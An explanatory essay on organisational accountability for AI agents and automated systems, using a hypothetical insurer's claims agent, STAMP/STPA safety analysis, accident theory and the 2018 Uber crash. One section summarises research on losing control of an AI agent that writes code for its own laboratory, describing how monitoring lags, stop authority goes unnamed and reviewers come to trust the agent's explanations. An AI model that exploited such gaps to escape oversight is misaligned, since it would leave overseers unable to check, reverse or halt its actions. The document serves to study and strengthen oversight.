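# How organisations stay responsible for what their AI systems do: permissions, staffing, deployment design and the power to stop

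## What an organisation decides when it delegates a function

Organisations handed work to automated systems long before today's AI. Autopilots hold aircraft on course, trading programs place orders, and government software works out who owes money. A delegated function is a task or decision that an organisation has handed to an automated system while remaining responsible for the result. More and more of these systems are AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or a company's own software. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the developer that built it is often a different company.

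*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), points out that delegating a job assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing the work. The deployer therefore has to make decisions that have little to do with how capable the system is: what it may access or change, who monitors it, what they can see and who may stop it.

A hypothetical insurer receives 2,000 small household claims a day, for things like stolen bicycles and spoiled food. It licenses an AI agent and connects the agent to its claims software. The agent reads each customer's form and receipts, checks them against the policy, and pays or refuses the claim. By the time the agent handles its first claim, the insurer has decided six things, whether or not anyone discussed them.

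| Decision | What the insurer chose | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment limit | €500 per claim without a person | Nothing caps the daily total, so one repeated error can cost far more than €500 |
| Records the agent can change | It adds notes to the claim file; it can read policies and bank details but not alter them | A wrong note misleads whoever opens the file next |
| Cases sent to staff | Claims over €500, suspected fraud, and claims the agent marks as uncertain | A confident but wrong refusal reaches nobody |
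| What staff see | The agent's summary and recommendation, with the receipts a click away | A summary that omits a fact looks just like a complete one |
| Who can switch it off | The claims manager and a deputy | Both go home at seven, and the agent works all night |
| Claims in progress after a stop | The payment system holds unsent money; open claims join a staff queue | Ten remaining handlers can assess 300 claims a day, and 2,000 arrive |

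The rule on refusals probably matters more than the payment limit, although most people would ask about the limit first. A wrong payment costs the insurer at most €500, and its own accountants may find it, whereas a wrong refusal costs the customer, who may not know that the claim was good and may never complain. High volume makes this worse. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), a commentary from the London School of Innovation, a business school, points out that a one per cent defect rate can mean hundreds of incidents a day in a large operation. At this insurer, that rate would affect twenty customers a day.

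Insurers have made these choices differently, even within one company. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its article *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026). It built a more cautious system in Australia for spoiled-food claims under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes seven agents that check coverage, weather, fraud and so on. The last agent writes a summary for an employee, who decides on payment. The 2026 article describes the employees' role in the Australian system as handling potential rejections, and the two accounts leave unclear whether a person still approves every payment. Another German insurer, DOMCURA, pays qualifying claims autonomously in about ten minutes, according to Microsoft (2026), which supplies software for the system.

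### Who did it, and who answers for it

Suppose the agent refuses a good claim for a water-damaged laptop. Asking who was responsible runs several questions together.

An AI agent can perform a task without having authority, which is the recognised right to decide. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company works without automation. The board sets strategy, management turns the strategy into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use discretion in cases the rules do not cover. Automated systems can take over the front-line work, but they do not become delegates in the legal sense. Technical access does not give them authority either. If an agent's account can pay out €5,000 but management approved only €500, the agent can make the larger payment but has no authority to do so.

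Caetano and colleagues also wrote that all discretion disappears when a machine takes over from front-line staff. That fits the scoring systems of 2022 better than today's agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language, which gives them more discretion over how to do the job. An insurer that tells its agent to refuse "unreasonable" claims has let the agent decide what is unreasonable, perhaps without realising it.

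Responsibility for the outcome is a duty to see that the function turns out properly. It is close to what *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a role. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, the paper distinguishes this from causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. In its framework, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot hold a moral or legal duty, whereas an institution can. So although the agent caused the wrong refusal, the insurer still had the duty to treat the customer properly.

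*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the insurer, the forum could be a regulator, an ombudsman, a court or its own board. Publishing statistics about the agent would not be enough, because the definition requires a particular forum to examine them. The possibility of consequences is also essential, but they need not be formal. Many ombudsmen, for example, obtain redress without the power to punish anyone.

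Scholars disagree about whether an AI system could itself be the actor in that relationship. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats this as a goal and complains that people too often cannot question or sanction today's AI. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it moves responsibility from developers, owners and operators onto the technology. The insurer's case supports Cooper and colleagues because, although an ombudsman could question the agent and read its logs, a fine would cost the agent nothing.

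A party is legally liable when the law can make it pay compensation or suffer a penalty, even if it did not directly cause the harm. Cooper and colleagues note that a party may become accountable or liable because it has money, because it can explain what happened, or because of its position in a hierarchy. Authors use these terms differently. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for instance, treats both responsibility and liability as parts of accountability.

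### Five controls

A deployer has five main ways of keeping hold of a function it has delegated, and each has a characteristic hole.

Deployment design covers where a system runs, how fast it acts, what it hands back to people and what it does when it fails. The insurer could start with bicycle claims only and hold each payment for an hour before releasing it. This limits the damage a fault does before anyone reacts, but someone still has to notice the fault within the hour.

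Permissions are technically enforced rights to read, change, delete, spend or send something. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its present task needs. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that restricting the resources an agent can reach is more feasible than restricting everything it might do. A permission can expire, apply only in one region, or require several people to agree. Requiring agreement is a form of approval gate, a point at which the system must wait for a person or a second system to allow an action. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes also narrowing permissions when there is less evidence to act on, so the insurer's agent might lose its power to pay storm claims whenever the weather data fails to arrive. Permissions can block actions but don't ensure that the permitted ones are wise, so an agent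 allowed to refuse claims can still refuse ones it should pay.

Evidence quality is the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of the information that the system acts on and that people use to judge its actions. Good evidence makes an error visible to anyone who checks, but poor evidence can mislead both the agent and its reviewer. If the agent misreads a receipt and bases its summary on that misreading, an employee who relies on the summary will make the same mistake.

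Staffing means assigning overseers, people who watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer can catch the occasional case that the rules don't cover, but cannot make up for a lack of information or time. The Executable Company's *Responsibility Before Automation*, an essay on the newsletter platform Substack, gives a useful checklist of what a reviewer needs: evidence, competence, time, authority and support. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can handle. They say that deployers need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate.

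Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or team to halt the system, together with the technical means to do it. Halting the system prevents it from doing further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. The system also has to end up in a safe state, where it does no further harm, and switching it off may not achieve that. At the insurer, switching it off would add 1,700 unanswered claims to the backlog each day, so a manager with the authority to stop it might well hesitate.

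### How advice becomes the decision

Suppose the insurer had begun more carefully, with the agent only drafting decisions and a handler making them. Each handler assesses 30 claims a day, at fifteen minutes each. The drafts are usually right, so handlers start to skim the receipts and finish early. Their manager notices and raises the target to 150 claims, which leaves three minutes for each. Handlers can accept a draft with one click but must write a reason for disagreeing. After two years, half of them have never assessed a claim from scratch. The procedure manual still names the handler as the decision-maker, and nobody ever proposed changing that.

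*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options, frames the trade-offs and supplies a plausible justification can acquire real authority while managers still give final approval. Park calls the result "delegated judgement".

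This mechanism can operate without AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives a precedent from Ming dynasty China, where scholars drafted proposals for the emperor to approve in vermilion ink. According to the paper, there was so much business that the draft effectively became the decision. In LSI's modern examples, recruiters adopt a ranking of candidates for convenience and later stop challenging its order, and a procurement team rarely grants exceptions to an automated risk score because the human route is slow. These examples make the drift plausible but don't measure how common it is.

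Lack of time is only part of the explanation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that people may lack the context or skill to judge a prepared decision, and that some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. People can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it.

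The customers are not necessarily worse off. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that supervision at high volume can turn into rubber-stamping, but says we must also ask what the delegation replaced. The agent may be more accurate than a tired handler was. But the insurer approved the agent as an adviser, expecting a person to catch its mistakes, and never tested it as the decision-maker it has become. *Accountability*, AI guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, tells government agencies to consider how they will review and retest a system when its use changes. A change that results from a productivity target is unlikely to trigger such a review.

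### Control in one place, blame in another

Three parties shaped what happened to the laptop claim. The developer trained the model. The insurer, as deployer, chose the permissions, workflow and targets. The handler, as frontline overseer, had some influence over one case at a time.

The deployer's control is large but limited. Park argues that a vendor's training fixes a range of recommendations, and that a customer's instructions can shift the system within that range but cannot widen it. Using 20 two-option management scenarios, Park compared versions of an open-weight model from before and after the vendor's alignment training, the stage that adapts a model to values such as safety and honesty. The later version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Two-option scenarios differ greatly from the work of a real claims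 department, and the finding does not cover organisations that run a model themselves and control its alignment. Still, an insurer that rents its model is responsible for some behaviour that it cannot fully adjust.

Blame tends to fall on the person nearest the event. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because a human operator with limited control absorbs responsibility for the failure of the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could know the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A handler who has only three minutes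 and a summary meets each condition only weakly.

The encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so missed the signs of an overdose. Other causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of earlier accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

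Porter and colleagues offer a way to spot an unfair assignment before anything goes wrong. A role should be clearly stated, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The handler's job is clearly stated, but it isn't achievable, because three minutes is too short for an independent assessment. The target of 150 claims also conflicts with the duty to check them. Both problems come from how the insurer set up the job, so only the insurer can fix them.

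### What kinds of evidence exist

Every source of evidence on whether the five controls work in practice has a gap. Accident theory suggests mechanisms to look for but doesn't establish how often they operate. Official investigators can often obtain internal documents and testimony, so their reports are the most detailed, but they study failures and not the days when the same control worked. Reports of incidents with AI agents are more recent and often rest on one party's account. Experimenters can change a single condition, such as the time allowed for a review, but they simplify the work to do so. Companies hold the best data on working deployments but select what they publish. Allianz's two articles, for example, give processing times and an automation rate but no error rate. Caetano and colleagues add that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever assessing it leaves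 room for discretion. Statutes and court rulings establish who owes which duty but provide little evidence of how many deployers fulfil it.

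## Theories of how organisations lose control of automated systems

The insurer's agent could refuse hundreds of valid claims in a week without any part of the system breaking. The agent would read the receipts, the claims software would record the refusals and the handlers would meet their targets. Older methods of safety analysis are poorly suited to this kind of loss, because they involve finding a failed part and tracing the chain of events from it. Since the 1970s, engineers and social scientists have developed other explanations, but they disagree about whether organisations can prevent such losses. Philosophers also disagree about who is responsible for them.

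### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who analysed the Therac-25 overdoses with Clark Turner, built STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model for these cases. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example in which every component worked as intended. Car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill one day because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, which is how cars travel on a ferry.

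STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the basic unit as a loop in which a controller (a person, team or program) gives instructions to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, a picture of the state the process is in, and chooses the next instruction based on that model. Many such loops make up a control structure, the chain of people, rules and machines that passes instructions down and information up. At the insurer, it runs from the regulator through the board and the claims manager to the agent. An accident happens when this structure fails to keep the process within its safety constraints, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor.

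A wrong process model can make a disastrous instruction look sensible. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters in mid-air because it received a signal that the craft had landed. This seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

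A whole company can hold a false belief about its own system for years. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The operators took the alarms for normal start-up behaviour and added heat, partly because their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Meanwhile an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. Leveson points out that the safety devices worked as designed until the reactor burst, and that most accident reports would have named only operator error as the cause.

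It is hard to imagine an accident that would refute STAMP, which is a weakness of the theory, because almost any loss looks like "inadequate control" in retrospect. The better test is whether people who use STAMP can find dangers before an accident happens.

### Analysing the claims agent

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for doing that. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps in detail. The insurer could follow them like this.

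The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, such as customers not getting money they are owed. They then identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard if the agent refuses claims and nobody else checks the refusals. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that someone other than the agent must check refusals.

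Next they draw the control structure, with an arrow for every instruction and every piece of feedback. The drawing alone would show the insurer that there is no feedback arrow for the error that matters most, because a customer who accepts a wrong refusal sends no signal back.

In the third step they ask how each instruction could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, given when it would do harm, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time.

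| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent passes a claim to staff | A confident, wrong refusal goes straight to the customer | Hundreds of routine claims bury the doubtful ones | A handler sees the claim after the refusal letter has gone | Does not apply |
| The claims manager raises the payment limit after a storm | Urgent claims just over €500 wait for weeks | The higher limit also covers bicycle claims, and fraudsters notice | The increase comes when the backlog has already formed | The increase stays in force for months |
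| The claims manager stops the agent | Wrong refusals continue all night | A false alarm adds 1,700 claims a day to the backlog | The stop comes after the money has left the bank | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the fault |

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the claims manager does not halt the agent during a run of bad refusals. The manager may have accurate figures but hesitate because of the backlog, or may believe all is well because the dashboard shows speed and total payments but not wrongful refusals. Even if the manager presses the switch, a second copy of the agent may keep running under a login that the switch doesn't cancel. Or the agent may stop but refusals keep arriving because the letters were already in the mail queue. These causes need different remedies, since a better dashboard would not stop letters that are already queued.

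### Can an organisation prevent these accidents?

STPA is based on the assumption that careful people can find most of the dangerous interactions in time. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, thought this was impossible in some systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sets out his argument and that of his main opponents.

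Perrow's theory concerns systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects the others, so there is little time to recover. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems with both properties where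 an accident would be catastrophic.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, among them American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety to their habits. Staff treat small failures as warnings of large ones. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

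Dulac and colleagues object that studying these organisations doesn't test Perrow's theory, because they lack the properties he described. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights. La Porte and a colleague also wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and they can put lifeboats on a ship without predicting every way it might sink. These are good points, although the paper offers STAMP as the better alternative and Leveson is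 one of its three writers.

To decide between the theories, researchers would need to study systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Raters who had not seen the accident records would score the systems on both properties and the organisations on their safety habits. If high-reliability researchers are right, organisations with good habits should have far fewer accidents per hour of operation. If Perrow is right, good habits should make little difference to this type of accident. The scoring has to come first because otherwise either side could explain away contrary evidence. After a decade without an accident, Perrow's supporters could say that it hasn't happened yet, and after an accident, their opponents could say that the organisation wasn't really a high-reliability one. Large accidents are so rare that the study might take decades. AI agents may eventually make a better test,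 since many companies run similar ones and their failures are smaller and more frequent.

The insurer can act before that question is answered. Holding each payment for an hour would loosen the coupling with little downside. The insurer could also copy the carrier's rule by letting any handler pause the agent but only the claims manager restart it.

### Drift under pressure

Neither theory explains well why a sound arrangement gets worse. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in the 1990s. He pictured daily work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can do, or accidents happen. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork. Both pressures move it towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest to see.

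The insurer's rising claims target fits this picture: the handlers saved effort, their manager saved money, and nobody chose to abolish the check.

Drift is harder to notice when decisions are spread across organisations. Dulac and colleagues describe the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory. Private laboratories took over the tests, but nobody required them to report contamination to the ministries responsible. In STAMP's terms, the ministries no longer received feedback from the system, although instructions were still being passed down to it.

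Rasmussen's most useful claim is that drift should have a predictable direction, because people look for cheaper and easier ways to work. But almost every organisation cuts some corners and most have no disaster, so an investigator who looks for drift after an accident will nearly always find it. To predict anything, an organisation would have to measure its remaining safety margin as it operates. Carlucci and colleagues suggest some measures for AI agents: the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules, each reviewer's workload, and the time from an alert to an intervention.

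### What automation leaves for people

Even without drift, automation tends to leave overseers poorly prepared for the cases where they are needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay about industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare, hard cases. Operators need practice to handle these, but the machine now does the work that used to give them practice. They also have to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot do that well for more than about half an hour. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, even though training looks least necessary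 for them.

Moerdijk fits this closely. According to Leveson, the plant's engineers had configured the automatic control system for normal operation, and it gave the operators little or no help during start-up, when they most needed it. The operators had no training in starting up the plant, and they had written the work instructions themselves without the experience to do so.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker where people have more time to take over. Operators at a chemical plant may have minutes, but a doubtful insurance claim can wait until tomorrow. The insurer could also keep its handlers in practice by giving each of them ten claims a week without the agent's draft. This would take some time, but it would also show how often the drafts are wrong. And an automated system may prevent more errors than the loss of skill causes. As with the experiments on automation bias, Bainbridge's argument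 identifies a mechanism, but the size of its effect in any particular job has to be measured.

### What the methods find in AI systems

In 2025 and 2026 several groups applied these ideas to loss of control over AI. In the most detailed study, Carlucci and colleagues analysed a composite AI laboratory, assembled from public documents, that lets an agent write code for its own systems. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in an organisation's published plans and one for studying how ordinary variation in people's work adds up.

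Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published safety frameworks mention a power to pause or restrict a model but do not name who holds it. The frameworks do name someone who may allow a model's temporary use inside the company before an audit is complete. Assigning the power to proceed but not the power to stop reverses the carrier's rule. The researchers add that the laboratories may have assigned stop authority internally without publishing the fact.

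Another weakness is that monitoring takes place after the agent has finished a session. Where the documents give a figure, a case takes around 30 minutes to reach a human reviewer. By then the laboratory may already have added the agent's code to its systems, so even a correct stop command can come too late.

The study also describes ways in which controls could decay without anyone breaking a rule:

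- The same policies govern the agent's permissions, the code reviews and the alert thresholds. Pressure to work faster can relax all of them together, so safeguards that look independent weaken at the same time.
- A new model can replace the old one overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to its predecessor.
- The agent's code gradually becomes the standard against which reviewers and tests judge its later code.
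- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code afresh. Carlucci and colleagues say this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

Two other papers are narrower. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) produced prompts to help safety staff look for AI-specific causes at each point in a control loop. They worked with a single simple loop and left out self-modifying systems and groups of interacting agents. They state that there can be no evidence yet on whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that the leading AI companies relied on workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts to identify hazards, and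 concluded that STPA can find causes that these unstructured methods may miss.

### Prediction or description

The STPA analysis by Carlucci and colleagues gives laboratories a list of hazards to check, but it does not show that the hazards occur in practice. They had no operational data and say they confirmed none of the hazards. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, and another instance of the model grouped them into about thirty types. They accept that different analysts would plausibly have produced a different set, and they decline to rank the hazards by likelihood.

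The best evidence that STPA can predict accidents is a 2022 comparison, reported by Leveson, of two analyses of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined its carbon dioxide removal system using HAZOP, the standard method in the process industry, which looks for deviations from intended conditions. The team recommended 436 actions but missed one of the weaknesses that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened and without being told about the fire. With less than half as many people and less than half the time, it identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections.

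This is impressive, but it involved only one plant, and the account comes from the method's inventor. The comparison also started from an incident that HAZOP had missed, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. A fairer study would include incidents that HAZOP had caught and would count how many of STPA's warnings were false alarms. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though that estimate was made in hindsight.

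*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a stronger test, which compares the causes listed in advance with what goes wrong over the system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare one method's list with another's. Even a good result would not give the insurer an error rate, because STPA identifies how a loss could happen but not how often it will. Leveson thinks such probabilities cannot be known. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people mistake passing it for being safe. This evidence supports using STPA to find gaps in a design, but not to certify that a deployment is safe.

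### Gaps in responsibility and misplaced blame

STAMP deliberately leaves blame aside. Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most effective models go beyond blame and help engineers learn from all the factors involved. But a court, or a customer whose claim was wrongly refused, still wants to know who is responsible.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. People are normally responsible for what they control and can foresee. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so it seems unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

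One reply is that someone chose to deploy the machine. A company that knows it cannot predict its agent's behaviour can keep the agent away from decisions where a surprise would do harm. Defenders of the responsibility gap can answer that this makes the company responsible for taking a risk, but not necessarily for a particular harm that no one could have foreseen. The two sides disagree about how specifically a company must be able to foresee a harm to be responsible for it. This question hardly arises for the insurer, since anyone could foresee that an agent with the power to refuse claims would wrongly refuse some.

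Elish's moral crumple zone concerns who actually gets the blame, whereas Matthias asked who deserves it. Both can be right about the same accident. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, it is convenient to blame the nearest human, and people often cite the safety driver in the fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example. Elish drew the concept from famous accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. The concept can also excuse too much, because the person nearest the event sometimes did have control. A handler who never opened the receipts for a claim would not be a crumple zone if they had fifteen minutes to review it, but probably would be if they had only three.

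Meaningful human control is an attempt to specify what should be in place before anything goes wrong. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, which makes the idea attractive for fast systems. The insurer could test for tracking by changing its policy on water damage and checking whether the agent's refusals change accordingly.

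It is hard to decide whose reasons the system should track. The finance department wants low payouts and customers want fair treatment, and an agent could track the finance department's reasons perfectly while ignoring the customers'. Reasons also differ in scope. A self-driving car can brake correctly at every junction and still fail to serve its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that if the reasons that matter are good reasons for anyone, then a system's tracking them does not identify any particular person as responsible. A company can also easily fake tracing by writing a name on an organisation chart without giving that person the knowledge or time the role needs.

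### Oversight as a duty to answer

Baum and colleagues build on the idea of meaningful human control to try to close the responsibility gap. They start from a dilemma Bainbridge would have recognised: an AI agent is of little use if a person must approve its every action, but if the person looks only at overall results, the harm may be done before a pattern appears. They propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts.

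Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the declined requests come from students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have approved of that pattern. Under their proposal, the leader writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which commitments matter (such as supervising students) and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards the leader checks what the agent did for patterns and revises the instructions.

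In return, the overseer becomes answerable for harm of the kind that the role exists to prevent, even if the overseer did nothing wrong. Being answerable means owing the people affected an explanation, which is different from being to blame. The overseer may be able to justify what happened, or to admit that it was wrong but show that the mistake was excusable. The overseer may be to blame only if neither defence succeeds. Several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so the developer's duty to explain does not reduce the deployer's.

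The main objection draws on the work of the philosopher David Shoemaker. On his view, people can answer only for conduct that they had an opportunity to judge differently, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues reply that the overseer had an earlier opportunity, when choosing precautions against that type of harm. This seems right as a reason to require an explanation from the overseer, which is a small burden, but it would be much less convincing as a reason for punishment. Baum and colleagues treat liability and compensation as separate questions.

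They also admit that a company can have all the written instructions and inspection records and still have no real control. They say an organisation should postpone using a system that cannot be overseen properly. But they restrict the account to a single person supervising one or more agents, and say it needs further work before it covers an institution. It therefore leaves out the insurer, where one manager writes the agent's instructions, another sets the handlers' targets, and quite possibly neither reads the refusals.

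## Crash investigations of driverless cars

Driverless cars record what their sensors detect and how their software responds, and some also film the person in the driver's seat. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct a failure of oversight to within a fraction of a second. The three best-documented cases involved different arrangements for oversight. Uber relied on a person in the car to catch mistakes, Cruise's car moved without waiting for anyone's approval, and Waymo's cars waited for remote staff who had too many requests to answer.

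### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A 44-year-old operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. The NTSB built its timeline of the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

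| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman about 107 metres ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
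| 1.2 | It predicts a collision that steering can no longer avoid, and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The car is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The system had several seconds of data on the woman, but whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that they did, because it trained its operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

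Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. At that speed, the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. The software would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

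Uber relied on the operator to cover this weakness, but the car gave no warning when the pause began. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late to act on. In practice, the operator had to notice every emergency without help.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which system's braking commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British research centre re-created the crash on a test track, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber had been testing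 on public roads without solving these problems, but after the crash it changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.

### The operator and the company

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other monitored the system and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that giving one person both jobs increased that operator's workload and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded a colleague to watch the road.

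The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber's camera recorded this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of her before the crash. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a colleague. Even so, in the previous eleven months they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use and dismissed nine of them. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as well as running the test programme.

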